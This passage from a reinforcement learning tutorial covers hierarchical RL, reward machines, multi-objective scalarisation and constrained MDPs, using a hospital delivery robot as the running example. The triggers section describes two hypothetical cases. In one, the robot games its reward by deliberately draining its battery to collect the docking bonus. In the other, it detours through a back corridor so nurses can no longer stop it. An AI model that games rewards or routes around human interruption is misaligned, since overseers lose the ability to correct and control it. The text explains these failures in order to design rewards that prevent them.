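Dietterich also tested a harder version of the problem, in which the taxi sometimes slips sideways and passengers may change their destination just after it sets off. MAXQ took about 40,000 steps to reach the best policy its hierarchy allowed, and ordinary Q-learning took roughly twice as long to reach the same level. MAXQ was faster because it ignored irrelevant facts; without this, it took longer to converge than ordinary Q-learning. Ordinary Q-learning eventually overtook the strict hierarchy, which was slow to respond when a passenger changed destination. MAXQ matched the best possible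 performance once the agent could reconsider its choice of subtask after every step.

A hierarchy can also produce a worse policy because it solves each subtask without regard to what comes next. Suppose the robot is in a room with two doors. The north door is three steps away, and the laboratory is ten steps beyond it. The south door is five steps away, and the laboratory is four steps beyond that. The quickest way to finish the subtask "leave the room" is through the north door, but the whole trip then takes 13 steps instead of the nine it would take through the south door.

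In Dietterich's terms, the 13-step policy is recursively optimal, meaning that each subtask's policy is the best one given the policies of the subtasks below it. It isn't hierarchically optimal, because the same hierarchy permits a better policy overall. The designer can correct this with pseudo-rewards of −10 at the north door and −4 at the south door, which make the two routes worth −13 and −9. But these numbers are the distances to the laboratory, which the agent was supposed to learn. An algorithm by Dean and Lin starts with guesses at these values and revises them, but it has to solve all the subtasks repeatedly and isn't always faster than learning without a hierarchy.

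Dietterich accepts the weaker kind of optimality because it makes skills reusable. A robot that has learned the quickest way out of a room can use it wherever it goes next. If the value of each door depends on the distance to the laboratory, the robot has to relearn the skill to go to the pharmacy instead.

The conditions for ending a subtask also need care, and Dietterich found it easy to get them wrong. Suppose the subtask for the next room ends when the robot reaches its goal or leaves that room. Unless the goal is very close, the quickest way to finish is to go back through the door. The robot then returns to the first room, leaves it again and repeats this forever.

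### Reward machines

A reward machine keeps the record of progress and the rewards in one structure. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, define it by four components:

- U is a finite set of machine states, which represent stages of the task.
- u₀ is the initial machine state.
- δᵤ gives the next machine state, based on the current one and the events that are now true.
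- δᵣ gives a reward function for each transition between machine states.

The designer also supplies a labelling function L, which lists the events that are true in each state of the environment. For the hospital robot, the events can be "in the ward" and "in the laboratory", assuming that entering the ward is enough to collect the sample. The machine then has three states.

| Current state | Event | Next state | Reward |
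|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (collect) | In the ward | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ (collect) | Anything else | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ (deliver) | In the laboratory | u₂ | 1 |
| u₁ (deliver) | Anything else | u₁ | 0 |
| u₂ (finished) | Anything | u₂ | 0 |

Every reward in this table is a fixed number, but δᵣ can also return a function of the robot's state and action. For example, the transition from u₁ to itself could subtract 0.1 for each jolt, which would penalize jolts only while the robot is carrying a sample. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) presents a later version that attaches the reward function to each machine state instead of each transition and can express the same tasks.

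The rewards depend on the past if the state is only the robot's position. They don't if the state is the pair ⟨s, u⟩ of environment state and machine state. These pairs form a new MDP, the product of the original MDP and the machine, with these transition probabilities:

P(⟨s′, u′⟩ | ⟨s, u⟩, a) = P(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise

The environment moves as before, and the machine changes state according to the events. In a corridor of 11 cells, the robot has 22 pairs to learn about before it finishes, one for each cell at each of the two stages. Any standard algorithm can learn a policy for the product, and an algorithm that finds the best policy for ordinary MDPs will also find the best policy here.

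Reward machines can also contain loops and conditional branches. They can express any reward that depends on the history only through patterns that regular expressions can describe. They have a finite number of states, so they can't count without an upper limit.

### Learning with a reward machine

Standard Q-learning on the product makes poor use of experience. If the robot wanders into the laboratory with an empty tray, it learns only that this earned nothing at the "collect" stage. It could also have learned from the same movement how to reach the laboratory, which will be useful later.

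Q-learning for reward machines (QRM) keeps a separate set of Q-values for each machine state and updates all of them after every step. For each machine state u, the algorithm works out the reward r and the next machine state u′ that would have followed if the machine had been in u. It then moves qᵤ(s, a) part of the way towards

r + γ max qᵤ′(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the next action a′. When the robot enters the laboratory without a sample, the target for u₀ is 0 plus the discounted value of continuing to search. The target for u₁ is 1, because the same step would have completed a delivery. With a step size of 0.5 and an old estimate of 0, the Q-value for that step at the "deliver" stage rises to 0.5 before the robot has collected anything.

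QRM also avoids the mistake with the two doors. Suppose a machine moves from "leave the room" to "reach the laboratory" when the robot goes through either door. The update for the first stage includes the next stage's value at the door the robot used. If the only reward is 1 for the delivery, and γ is 0.9, the 13-step route has a value of 0.28 and the nine-step route 0.43, so the robot learns to use the south door. With a table of Q-values, QRM converges to the best policy as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state, but this guarantee does not hold when a neural network estimates the values.

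In 2018, Toro Icarte and colleagues compared QRM with ordinary Q-learning and with hierarchical methods in two grid worlds. One was an office where the agent had to deliver coffee and mail or patrol four places without stepping on decorations. The other was a simplified Minecraft with ten tasks, such as collecting wood and iron to build a bridge. QRM learned about as fast as the hierarchical methods, but they settled on worse policies. In the office, ordinary Q-learning had not found the best policy after 50,000 steps.

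The 2020 paper added CRM, which gives the same results as QRM when both use tables, but uses one neural network for all stages in larger problems. It also added a hierarchical method, HRM, which learns a skill for each transition of the machine. The clearest comparison used a simulated cheetah with six joints, which had to run back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps. By the end of training, CRM averaged nine laps and HRM about six. HRM overshot because it learned to run at full speed until it reached each point, while CRM learned to slow down before the turn. A standard algorithm without either method was no better than random after 30 million steps.

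HRM did better when the cheetah had to pass a series of points in a straight line, because running at full speed to each point is close to the best way to reach the last one. HRM took fewer than 90 steps, while CRM took 120 in some runs but was unreliable. CRM's extra updates didn't help much, because a step was unlikely to earn a reward at any stage until the cheetah got near the end. The two tasks suggest that solving stages separately is reasonable when finishing one stage quickly also leaves the agent well placed for the next.

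These extra updates take computing time. When learning several tasks at once, CRM took 32 seconds in the office, while the standard method took 2.9 seconds. In a continuous world of moving balls, CRM took 23.4 hours and the standard method 3.1 hours. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that computers can perform the updates in parallel. The extra computation may be worthwhile for a physical robot, where each step of experience is slow and costly.

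The machine can also supply intermediate rewards without changing which policy is best. The algorithm gives each machine state u a potential, Φ(u), and adds γΦ(u′) − Φ(u) to the reward for moving from u to u′. In the coffee task, with γ at 0.9, the potentials are −0.9 before the agent has the coffee, −1 afterwards and 0 at the end. The agent receives 0.09 for each step spent looking for coffee and 0.1 for each step spent carrying it. Breaking a decoration before getting the coffee ends the run and gives a reward of 0.9. That is no better than searching forever, which also has a discounted value of 0.9, and only a delivery yields more. These extra rewards sped up QRM and Q-learning in the grid worlds but not in the continuous ones.

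### Writing the sequence in temporal logic

Designers can describe the same sequence in linear temporal logic instead of drawing a machine. The robot's task is "eventually (in the ward and eventually in the laboratory)". Once the robot has visited the ward, the formula still to satisfy is "eventually in the laboratory", so the remaining formula records progress as a machine state does.

This formula allows the robot to pass through the laboratory before it goes to the ward. If that would contaminate the laboratory, the designer has to add the condition "not in the laboratory until in the ward".

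A common approach is to translate the formula into a finite state machine, reward the agent when the machine reaches an accepting state, and learn on the product of the machine and the environment. A run either satisfies a formula or doesn't, so this approach only rewards complete success. A reward machine can also give different rewards for different behaviour, such as 1 point for a delivery and 0.5 for returning an undelivered sample to the ward. Programs can translate several formal languages into reward machines, so the designer can write the task in whichever of these is convenient and still use QRM to learn it.

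### Learning the machine from data

If the designer can't write down the stages of a task, the agent may be able to infer them from experience, for example by looking for the smallest machine that matches the recorded runs. Suppose the robot earns nothing in a run where it visits only the laboratory, and 1 point in a run where it visits the ward and then the laboratory. A machine with a single state and a fixed reward for each event can match both runs only if it gives the point for entering the ward. A third run, in which the robot visits only the ward and earns nothing, rules that out. The machine therefore needs at least two states before the end of the task.

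Toro Icarte and colleagues cite several methods for learning reward machines from experience, all of which assumed a correct labelling function. The agent could discover that the ward comes before the laboratory, but someone had to tell it that "in the ward" was an event worth tracking. In 2020, it was still an open question how to learn the events and the machine together.

Unreliable event detectors also cause problems. If the robot's sensor misses one ward visit in ten, the machine sometimes stays in u₀ while the robot carries a sample to the laboratory, so a real delivery earns no reward. This can happen with both hand-written and learned machines.

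### Parts that may come in any order

A reward machine for a task whose n parts can be completed in any order needs 2ⁿ states, one for each subset of parts the agent may have completed. If the robot must visit ten wards in any order before it goes to the laboratory, QRM would learn a separate set of Q-values for each of the 1,024 states, even though the way to ward 3 is the same whether or not the robot has already visited ward 7.

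Levina and colleagues reduce this repetition in two steps. In an agenda reward machine, each state has a label that lists the remaining parts (the agenda), the current objective and the number of transitions since the start. States with the same label share their Q-values. For example, once the robot has collected two boxes, it no longer matters which one it collected first.

A coupled reward machine then splits each state where the agent has a choice into one state for each remaining part. The agent is in all these coupled states at once and learns one policy for each part. For the ten wards and the laboratory, it needs 11 policies instead of 1,024. A separate high-level policy chooses which part to do next, using a table of the fewest steps the agent has ever taken to finish the task from each coupled state. If the table shows 12 steps for starting with box 1 and 10 for starting with box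 2, the agent goes to box 2.

The table still grows exponentially, because it needs entries for every subset. The ten-ward task has 5,121 coupled states. But each entry is a single number, whereas a set of Q-values has a number for every position and action. On a grid with 100 cells and four actions, the coupled method would store 9,521 numbers and QRM 409,600.

Learning one policy for each part could bring back the problem of the two doors, so Levina and colleagues make the reward for finishing a part depend on the length of the whole run. This reward is 1 if the run is as short as the shortest so far, and γᵏ⁺¹ if it is k steps longer and there are no other rewards along the way. With γ at 0.9, if the reward were always 1, leaving by the north door in three steps would be worth 0.81 and leaving by the south door in five would be worth 0.66. But the northern route makes the whole run four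 steps longer than necessary, which reduces its reward to 0.59 and its value to 0.48, so the robot chooses the south door.

This reward can become too small to learn from, so the designer sets a minimum for it. If the minimum is too high, the agent may again prefer the locally quickest route. For the world of moving balls, Levina and colleagues tried minimums corresponding to delays of 0 to 100 steps and chose 80.

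They compared the method with QRM and CRM on three tasks: delivering two to eight boxes one at a time, taking coffee to two to six offices, and touching two to five moving balls. In the reported results, the coupled method learned fastest on all three. Ordinary reward machines ran out of memory on the delivery task with more than five boxes. The coupled method's running time grew linearly with the number of parts, while CRM's grew exponentially. When the researchers replaced the reward based on run length with a constant 1 in the moving-ball task, the agent settled on worse policies, as the two-door example would suggest.

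In the delivery task, CRM also has less to learn from as the run goes on, because collected boxes disappear from the grid. When the agent returns to a cell where it collected a box, CRM can't use that visit to learn about stages at which the box would still be there. The coupled method didn't slow down in this way.

Levina and colleagues claim optimal solutions only for deterministic environments. Randomness is a problem because the table records only the fewest steps. If a ward is usually 20 steps away but the robot once reached it in eight because a lift happened to be waiting, the table keeps the eight, and the robot may go on choosing that ward first.

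## Simultaneous sub-goals: several returns at once

With simultaneous sub-goals, the designer must decide which mix of returns is best. Most designers use a weighted sum, because ordinary learning algorithms can optimise it without changes. But a weighted sum cannot express some reasonable preferences, such as wanting a robot to serve two wards equally even if it makes fewer deliveries overall.

### The weighted sum

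Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, model these tasks as multi-objective MDPs. Such a model is an ordinary MDP in which each reward is a list of numbers, one for each source. The return vector is then

V = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here E stands for the average over runs, and each r is the list of rewards from one step. A weighted sum turns the vector into one number:

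w·V = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + wₙVₙ

In the earlier example of speed and smooth driving, the fast policy earns (−20, −9), the gentle one (−35, −2) and the clumsy one (−38, −5). If time has weight w and jolts have weight 1 − w, the fast policy scores −9 − 11w and the gentle one −2 − 33w, so the fast policy is better when w is above about 0.32. The clumsy policy always scores 3 points less than the gentle one.

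Raising w from 0.1 to 0.3 changes nothing here, but raising it further to 0.35 replaces one policy with the other. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) warn in *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning* that outcomes often don't change in proportion to weights, so a designer who wants a power system to double its average output can't simply double the reward for output.

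Standard algorithms can optimise a weighted sum because the order of weighting, adding and averaging makes no difference:

w·E[r₁ + γr₂ + …] = E[w·r₁ + γ(w·r₂) + …]

The left side applies the weights to the return vector, and the right side applies them to the rewards at each step. Since the two are equal, the designer can replace each list of rewards with its weighted sum and treat the result as an ordinary reward. Most standard algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which links the Q-value of an action to the Q-values at the next step. With weights it becomes

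Q(s, a) = E[w·r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

where the maximum is over the next action a′. The equation looks only forwards. Rewards that the agent has already collected add the same amount to every option, so the agent can ignore them when it chooses.

Even when returns are combined in a weighted sum, tracking each one separately preserves information that the total hides. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, a robot breaks a vase, and the separate values show that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the family dog by half a percentage point. The owner can then dispute either that estimate or the robot's priorities.

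Separate returns also help when the weights are unknown during training. Roijers and colleagues describe a transport system that must trade commuters' time against pollution, where the price of pollution credits changes daily. Recomputing the plan every day may take too long, so the operator can instead compute a set of policies once that includes a best one for every possible price. Barrett and Narayanan's convex hull value iteration does this by storing a set of return vectors for each state and action instead of a single Q-value. It keeps only the vectors that are best under some choice of weights.

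### The Pareto front and what weights can reach

One policy dominates another if its return is at least as high for every source and higher for at least one. The Pareto front consists of the policies that no other policy dominates. In that example, the gentle policy dominates the clumsy one, so the front contains only the fast and gentle policies. Each of these is best for some weights.

A front can contain policies that no choice of weights makes optimal. Suppose the robot collects samples from a north ward and a south ward, and each ward is a reward source that gives 1 point per sample delivered. In one shift, the robot can deliver ten samples from the north ward, ten from the south ward, or, because travelling between the wards takes time, only four from each. The return vectors are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). None of these policies dominates another, so all three are on the front.

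With a weight of w on the north ward and 1 − w on the south, the policies score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the two extreme policies always scores at least 5, so the shared policy is never best, as in the conjunctive example. If the robot could deliver six samples from each ward, the shared policy would score 6 and would be best for any w between 0.4 and 0.6. On a graph of the returns, (6, 6) lies beyond the line from (10, 0) to (0, 10), while (4, 4) lies inside it. A policy can have the highest weighted score only if it lies on the outer edge of the plotted returns, which researchers call the convex hull.

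A hospital might still prefer (4, 4). Similarly, in an example from Roijers and colleagues, the owner of a mining company might choose a poorer site with two minerals over richer sites with only one, to satisfy clients who want different things. Such a preference implies a non-linear utility function, one that is not a weighted sum of the returns. A simple example is the smaller of the two returns, which is 4 for the shared policy and 0 for the single-ward policies.

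If the robot tosses a coin before each shift to decide which ward to serve, its return vector is (5, 5), which dominates (4, 4). Roijers and colleagues explain that random mixtures of policies on the convex hull can match or dominate every other policy. A designer who accepts such mixtures never needs to compute the rest of the Pareto front. Those other policies matter only when the utility function is non-linear and the policy must be deterministic. Medicine might require a deterministic policy, because choosing a patient's treatment by coin toss could be unethical.

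Deterministic policies can sometimes get a similar benefit by alternating between actions. In an example that Roijers and colleagues adapt from White, an agent stays in a single state and has three actions, with rewards (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With γ = 0.9, always taking the balanced action returns (10, 10), while alternating between the other two returns about (15.8, 14.2). No policy that depends only on the state can alternate this way, because the agent must remember which action it took last.

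### Averaging before or after applying the utility function

The coin toss gives each ward five samples per shift on average, but in any single shift one ward gets nothing. Whether this is acceptable depends on when the designer applies the utility function u.

The scalarised expected return, u(E[R]), is u applied to the average returns, where R is the list of returns from one run. The expected scalarised return, E[u(R)], is the average of u(R) over runs. If u is the smaller of the two returns, and the robot always delivers the number of samples stated, the scores are as follows.

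| Policy | Average returns | Scalarised expected return | Expected scalarised return |
|---|---|---|---|
| North ward only | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| South ward only | (0, 10) | 0 | 0 |
| Both wards | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss each shift | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |

A designer should use the scalarised expected return when good runs can make up for bad ones. If the wards send routine samples that keep for days, the hospital cares about the average over many shifts, and the coin toss is the best of these policies. If the samples spoil overnight, each shift has to go well, so the designer should use the expected scalarised return, which favours serving both wards.

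Hayes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a commuter. If the employer is flexible, early arrivals can make up for late ones, so the average journey matters. If the employer fines every late arrival, the commuter needs a plan that works each day. A patient choosing a treatment also cares about a single outcome, since there may be no second attempt.

With a weighted sum the two criteria always agree. Conjunctive sub-goals, which succeed or fail run by run, need the expected scalarised return.

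### Non-linear utility and the record of past rewards

Chebyshev scalarisation is another way to reach policies that weights miss. The designer picks an ideal point z, usually at or slightly beyond the best return for each source, and measures how far each return falls short of it. The score is the largest weighted shortfall, which the agent tries to minimise:

max over i of wᵢ|Vᵢ − zᵢ|

With an ideal point of (10, 10) and weights of one half, each single-ward policy scores 5 because it falls 10 samples short for one ward. The shared policy falls 6 short for both, so it scores 3, the lowest and best of the three. It remains the best policy only when the weight on the north ward is between 0.375 and 0.625.

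The drawback is that scores no longer add up over time. In an example slightly simplified from Roijers and colleagues, the ideal point is (3, 3) and an agent receives (0, 3) and then (3, 0), without discounting. The total is (3, 3), so the shortfall is 0. Scored separately, each step has a largest weighted shortfall of 1.5, for a total of 3. Replacing each reward with its score would therefore penalise a perfect run.

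For the same reason, the best action can depend on what the agent has already collected. Suppose the utility is again the smaller return, and the agent chooses between a final reward of (4, 4) and one of (0, 5). If it has collected (3, 3) so far, the totals are (7, 7) and (3, 8), so it should take (4, 4). If it has collected (5, 0), the totals are (9, 4) and (5, 5), so it should take (0, 5). An agent that follows the ordinary Bellman equation makes the same choice in both cases because the state is the same.

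Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé, in *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, used the Chebyshev score without such a record. Their agent keeps one Q-value per source, chooses the action with the lowest Chebyshev score, and otherwise updates as in ordinary Q-learning. One test was Deep Sea Treasure, a grid where a submarine can reach ten treasures that become more valuable with distance. The aims are to find a valuable treasure and to do so quickly. Every treasure is on the Pareto front, but the front curves inwards, so a weighted sum can pick only the nearest or the farthest.

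The researchers ran both methods with a range of weights and measured the area of the graph that the resulting policies dominated, measured from a fixed reference point. The average was 938 for Chebyshev scores and 762 for weighted sums. Chebyshev scores also did better in a three-objective task in which an underpowered car had to escape a valley. So the method finds more of the front in practice, but an agent that ignores past rewards can still make the mistake in the example above.

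The remedy is the same as for consecutive sub-goals, which is to add the missing information to the state. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, prove that the expected scalarised return satisfies a Bellman equation if the state includes the rewards collected so far, R, and the number of steps left, t. Without discounting, the equation is

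V(s, R, t) = max over a of E[V(s′, R + r, t − 1)]

and the value at the end of the run is V(s, R, 0) = u(R). The agent in effect receives a single reward, u(R), when the run ends. With discounting, r shrinks by a factor of γ for every step already taken.

Their example is a robot taxi that starts in neighbourhood A with three steps left before it must recharge. A ride within A or within B takes one step, and so does driving from A to B. Counting rides in A and B as separate returns, the taxi can earn (3, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 2), and no weighted sum of the two ranks (1, 1) highest. If the utility function is the square root of the product of the two returns, (1, 1) scores 1 and the others score 0. To earn (1, 1), the taxi has to give one ride in A and then drive to B, so it must choose different actions in A before and after the first ride. It can distinguish the two occasions by the rewards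 it has already received.

The best action can also depend on the number of steps left. Suppose the utility function is the sum of the square roots of the returns, and the taxi is in A and has earned (1, 0). With two steps left, it should drive to B and give a ride there, for a score of 2, since two more rides in A would score only 1.73. With one step left, it doesn't have time to give a ride in B, so it should give another ride in A.

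### An algorithm with a guarantee

A full record of past rewards could take a huge number of values, so Peng and colleagues round each total down to a multiple of a step size α. Their algorithm, Reward-Aware Value Iteration, then works backwards from the end of the run and finds the best action for each combination of state, rounded totals and time left. If α is small enough, the policy's expected utility is guaranteed to be within any chosen margin of the best possible.

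The guarantee requires a smooth utility function, so that small rounding errors cannot cause large changes in utility. This rules out a hard threshold. The reward for an action in a given state must also be deterministic, although the next state can be random.

The running time grows in proportion to |S|²|A|(T/α)ᵈ, where |S| is the number of states, |A| the number of actions, T the number of steps and d the number of sources. With 100 steps and α at 1, the last factor is 10,000 for two sources and 10 billion for five. The algorithm can process many combinations in parallel, and running it on a graphics processor made it about 560 times faster in the researchers' tests. A companion algorithm handles environments with unknown dynamics by alternating between exploration and planning. Its running time is also exponential in the number of sources.

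The researchers tested the planning algorithm on a 15-by-15 grid where a taxi served two to five queues of passengers. On the geometric mean of the returns, which rewards balance, the algorithm scored 7.56 with two queues, compared with 6.41 for the best alternative. With five queues, the scores were 2.31 and 1.18. An agent trained on an equally weighted sum scored 0 in both cases, because the geometric mean is 0 if any queue receives no service.

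The algorithm didn't always get the best score. With two queues and the smallest return as the utility, it scored 3.00, while a simple policy that served each queue in turn for a fixed time scored 4.07. The algorithm's policy was therefore not optimal. The guarantee did not apply to these tests because they used much coarser rounding than it requires.

### Average returns in random environments

Adding past rewards to the state solves the problem for the expected scalarised return, but not for the scalarised expected return. The latter applies the utility function to average returns, so the best action in one run can depend on what happens in other runs.

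Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025) studied this in *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*, using a small task called Space Traders. A ship flies from planet A to planet B and back. For each leg it can fly indirectly, which is slow but safe, fly directly, which succeeds 90 per cent of the time, or teleport, which is instant and succeeds 85 per cent of the time. A failure on either leg ends the run. The agent should be as quick as possible while completing at least 88 per cent of its trips.

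This goal is a constraint on the return vector, expressed as a non-linear utility function. The best deterministic policy is to fly directly to B and return indirectly, which succeeds 90 per cent of the time and takes 14.5 units of time on average. Flying out indirectly and returning directly has the same success rate but takes 19.9 units.

The agent used a form of Q-learning that keeps separate Q-values for success and time and records the expected rewards so far. It found the best policy in only one of 20 training runs. In 13 runs it settled on the reverse policy, and in two it chose a policy that missed the 88 per cent target. When the learning rate was gradually reduced to make the estimates more stable, the agent chose the reverse policy in all 20 runs.

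The failure comes from choosing each action locally. At planet B, the agent chooses to fly home directly because this is quicker than the indirect route and succeeds 90 per cent of the time, which meets the target. But if the ship also flew directly to B, one run in ten has already failed, so the overall success rate is only 81 per cent. The agent's record at B omits those failed runs because they never reach B. Once the agent has settled on a direct flight home, it can meet the target only by flying to B indirectly.

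Ding and colleagues tried several remedies. A penalty of 1 point for failure let the agent infer from its expected rewards how risky the first leg had been, and it found the best policy in all 20 runs. It never did when they added an intermediate stop that delayed the penalty. Keeping statistics about episodes that never reached the current state also worked in all 20 runs of the original task, but failed in all 20 runs of a variant with different travel times, partly because the statistics included exploratory actions.

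The most reliable remedy was to choose a whole policy before each run and learn each policy's average return vector. With a falling learning rate, this succeeded in at least 19 of 20 runs on every version tested. Space Traders has only nine deterministic policies, but a task with three actions and ten states has 59,049, so the method doesn't scale.

Estimation errors also caused failures. With a constant learning rate, choosing whole policies succeeded in only 14 of 20 runs of the original task. A few lucky trips could push the estimated success rate of flying directly both ways above 88 per cent, and the agent would then choose that policy as the best. A small error can make an unacceptable policy look like the best one when the objective has a threshold, whereas with a weighted sum it can only make the agent confuse two actions whose true scores are close.

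The task is easier if the designer accepts random choices between policies. Teleporting to B and returning indirectly succeeds 85 per cent of the time and takes 8.5 units on average, while flying indirectly both ways always succeeds and takes 22. Using the first plan in 80 per cent of runs and the second in the rest meets the target exactly and takes 11.2 units on average, less than the best deterministic policy. The designer can find both plans with weighted sums.

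### One value function per source

A weighted sum also lets the designer divide the learning by reward source. In modular reinforcement learning, each source has its own learner, which estimates Q-values for that source's rewards alone. The agent adds up the estimates, with weights if necessary, and takes the action with the highest total. This only makes sense if the rewards share a scale. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) introduced a version called Q-decomposition.

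Giving each reward source its own learner lets that learner ignore whatever doesn't affect its source. *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) applies this idea to driving, where a car that has to avoid several road users can learn to avoid one and combine the results. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) uses a larger example for its tests, the maze game Pac-Boy. The player gains 1 point for each fruit collected and loses 10 for touching either of two ghosts. With 76 positions and 75 places where fruit can appear, the game has about 10²⁸ states, but a learner concerned with a single fruit needs only the player's position and whether that fruit is still there.

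Adding the estimates can give the wrong total if each learner calculates its estimate as though it will control the next choice. Suppose the robot is at a junction and can enter a storeroom or take an exit. In the storeroom it can earn 1 point for either the north ward or the south ward, but not both, and the run then ends. The exit gives 0.7 points to each ward. Rewards are not discounted.

The north ward's learner gives the storeroom a value of 1, because the robot could serve the north ward there. The south ward's learner also gives it a value of 1, because the robot could serve the south ward. The total is 2, which beats the exit's 1.4, so the robot enters the storeroom and earns 1 point. The estimates again describe futures that cannot both happen, as they did when an agent took the minimum of separately learned values. In symbols,

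max over a of [Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a)] ≤ max over a of Q₁(s, a) + max over a of Q₂(s, a)

and the two sides differ whenever the sources favour different actions. Addition commutes with averaging, which is why the weighted sum works, but it does not commute with taking a maximum.

This error can stop an agent from doing anything useful. Laroche and colleagues describe a state where the agent can collect one source's reward, collect the other's, or wait. Collecting either reward ends the run. If both rewards are 1 and γ is 0.9, collecting one has a total value of 1. Waiting has an estimated total value of 1.8, because each learner values it at 0.9, as if the agent will collect that learner's reward on the next step. The agent therefore waits forever and receives no reward. Laroche and colleagues call such a state an attractor.

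Attractors also occur when an agent is moving around. Suppose there are three fruits, each two steps away, to the north, east and west of the agent, and a wall to the south. Walking towards any fruit takes the agent further from the other two. With γ at 0.9, each such move has a total value of 2.36, while bumping into the wall has a value of 2.43, so the agent keeps bumping into the wall. Adding some randomness to its choices doesn't remove the error in the values.

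Lowering γ helps. There are no attractors when γ is at most 1/(|A| − 1), provided that every move is reversible, no reward is negative and nothing is random. With four actions, this limit is one third. But at that value, a reward that arrives after five further steps is worth only 0.4 per cent of its full value, so the agent becomes very short-sighted. Attractors are also impossible if no action is worse for any source than waiting a step. This can be true in scheduling, where work on one job doesn't undo another, but rarely in navigation.

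### Evaluating the policy that the agent follows

A better correction is for every learner to evaluate the action the agent will take next. If the robot would serve the north ward in the storeroom, the storeroom is worth 1 to the north ward's learner and 0 to the south ward's. If it would choose between the wards by tossing a coin, the storeroom is worth 0.5 to each. The total is 1 in both cases, so the robot takes the exit and earns 1.4.

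SARSA makes this correction because it updates each estimate with the value of the agent's actual next action. The target for source i is

rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a′)

where a′ is the same action for every source. Adding these targets gives the total reward plus γ times the total Q-value of a′, which is exactly the target that a single learner would use for the summed reward. Russell and Zimdars found that local SARSA learners achieve a globally optimal policy, while local Q-learners, which use the maximum for their own source, do not.

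The correction is harder to apply when each learner sees only part of the state. A learner that tracks one fruit can't predict where the agent will go next if that depends on the ghosts and the other fruit. Laroche and colleagues prove that their version of the correction finds the best overall policy when every learner sees the full state, but they have no guarantee that it converges when the learners see less. Designers usually split the task to avoid using the full state, so they lose either the guarantee or much of the benefit of splitting it.

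In Pac-Boy, the correction worked well despite this. Learners that each assumed they controlled the agent got stuck in attractors when γ was high. With a low γ, they scored well, but their performance became very unstable when the researchers added noise. Other learners assumed that the agent's future actions would be random. This avoids attractors, and an earlier system had used it successfully in Ms. Pac-Man, but in Pac-Boy it made the agent too cautious to collect fruit near ghosts. Learners that evaluated the agent's actual policy achieved high scores and coped with the noise.

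## Conditional sub-goals: triggers, constraints and priorities

A delivery robot might need to recharge only when its battery is low, and to deliver quickly as long as spills stay rare. Both sub-goals are conditional, but the first depends on a trigger and the second on a constraint, so they need different methods. The robot can learn to manipulate the trigger, and a fixed penalty for each spill may enforce the constraint only by making the robot give up deliveries.

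### Triggers and the incentive to manipulate them

If the state includes the battery's charge, a reward given only for docking with a low battery is an ordinary function of state and action. Standard Q-learning can therefore learn to keep delivering at 60 per cent charge and to head for the charger at 15 per cent.

The method fails if the designer leaves the battery's charge out of the state. Suppose docking earns 5 points when the battery is below 20 per cent and nothing otherwise, and the battery is low on one in eight visits to the charger. Docking then appears to be worth 0.625 points on every visit, whether or not the battery is low. A trigger that depends on an earlier event needs a record of that event, such as the state of a reward machine.

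A robot that observes its battery level can learn to drain the battery deliberately to earn the docking reward. Suppose each delivery takes ten minutes and earns 1 point, and docking with a low battery earns 5. A full battery falls below 20 per cent after six deliveries, and recharging takes 20 minutes. The intended cycle of six deliveries and a recharge earns 11 points in 80 minutes, or 8.25 an hour. But the robot can drain the battery in ten minutes by spinning its wheels, which earns 5 points every half-hour, or 10 an hour, without any deliveries. With these numbers, any docking reward above 3.6 points makes draining the battery the better policy.

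The designer can remove this incentive by subtracting 5 points whenever the battery falls below 20 per cent. The docking reward then only offsets this penalty, so the intended cycle earns 4.5 points an hour and spinning earns nothing. The potentials used with reward machines cancel over a full cycle in the same way. The robot still has a reason to recharge, since a flat battery would end its deliveries.

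In other cases the robot gains by avoiding the trigger. Suppose it must stop for ten minutes whenever a nurse at the desk signals, and the penalty for disobeying is large enough that it always stops. If a nurse signals on 30 per cent of trips past the desk, waiting adds an average of three minutes to that route. A back corridor adds only two minutes, so the robot learns to use it, and the nurses can no longer stop it. Giving the robot 0.1 points for each minute it waits, the same rate it earns by delivering, would remove the reason for the detour. A higher rate would give it a reason to pass the desk more often than it needs to.

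### The constrained MDP

Suppose the robot has two policies. The fast one makes 10 deliveries an hour and spills in 3 per cent of hours. The slow one makes 6 deliveries an hour and never spills. The hospital accepts spills in at most 1 per cent of hours.

A constrained MDP expresses this as

maximise V₀(π) subject to Vᵢ(π) ≥ cᵢ for i = 1, …, m

where π is a policy, V₀ is the average reward to maximise, and each other average Vᵢ has a limit cᵢ. Here V₀ is deliveries per hour, V₁ is minus the percentage of hours with a spill, and c₁ is −1.

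The fast policy breaks the limit, while the slow one is more cautious than the hospital requires. If the robot uses the fast policy for a fraction p of its hours, it has a spill in 3p per cent of all its hours, so p can be at most one third. Using the fast policy a third of the time gives 7.33 deliveries an hour, the most these two policies can achieve within the limit.

### What a fixed penalty can select

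The usual way to solve a constrained MDP is to turn the limits into penalties. The Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = V₀(π) + λ₁(V₁(π) − c₁) + … + λₘ(Vₘ(π) − cₘ)

where each λᵢ, called a multiplier, is zero or positive. If the multipliers are fixed, this is a weighted sum with a constant added, so a standard learning algorithm can maximise it.

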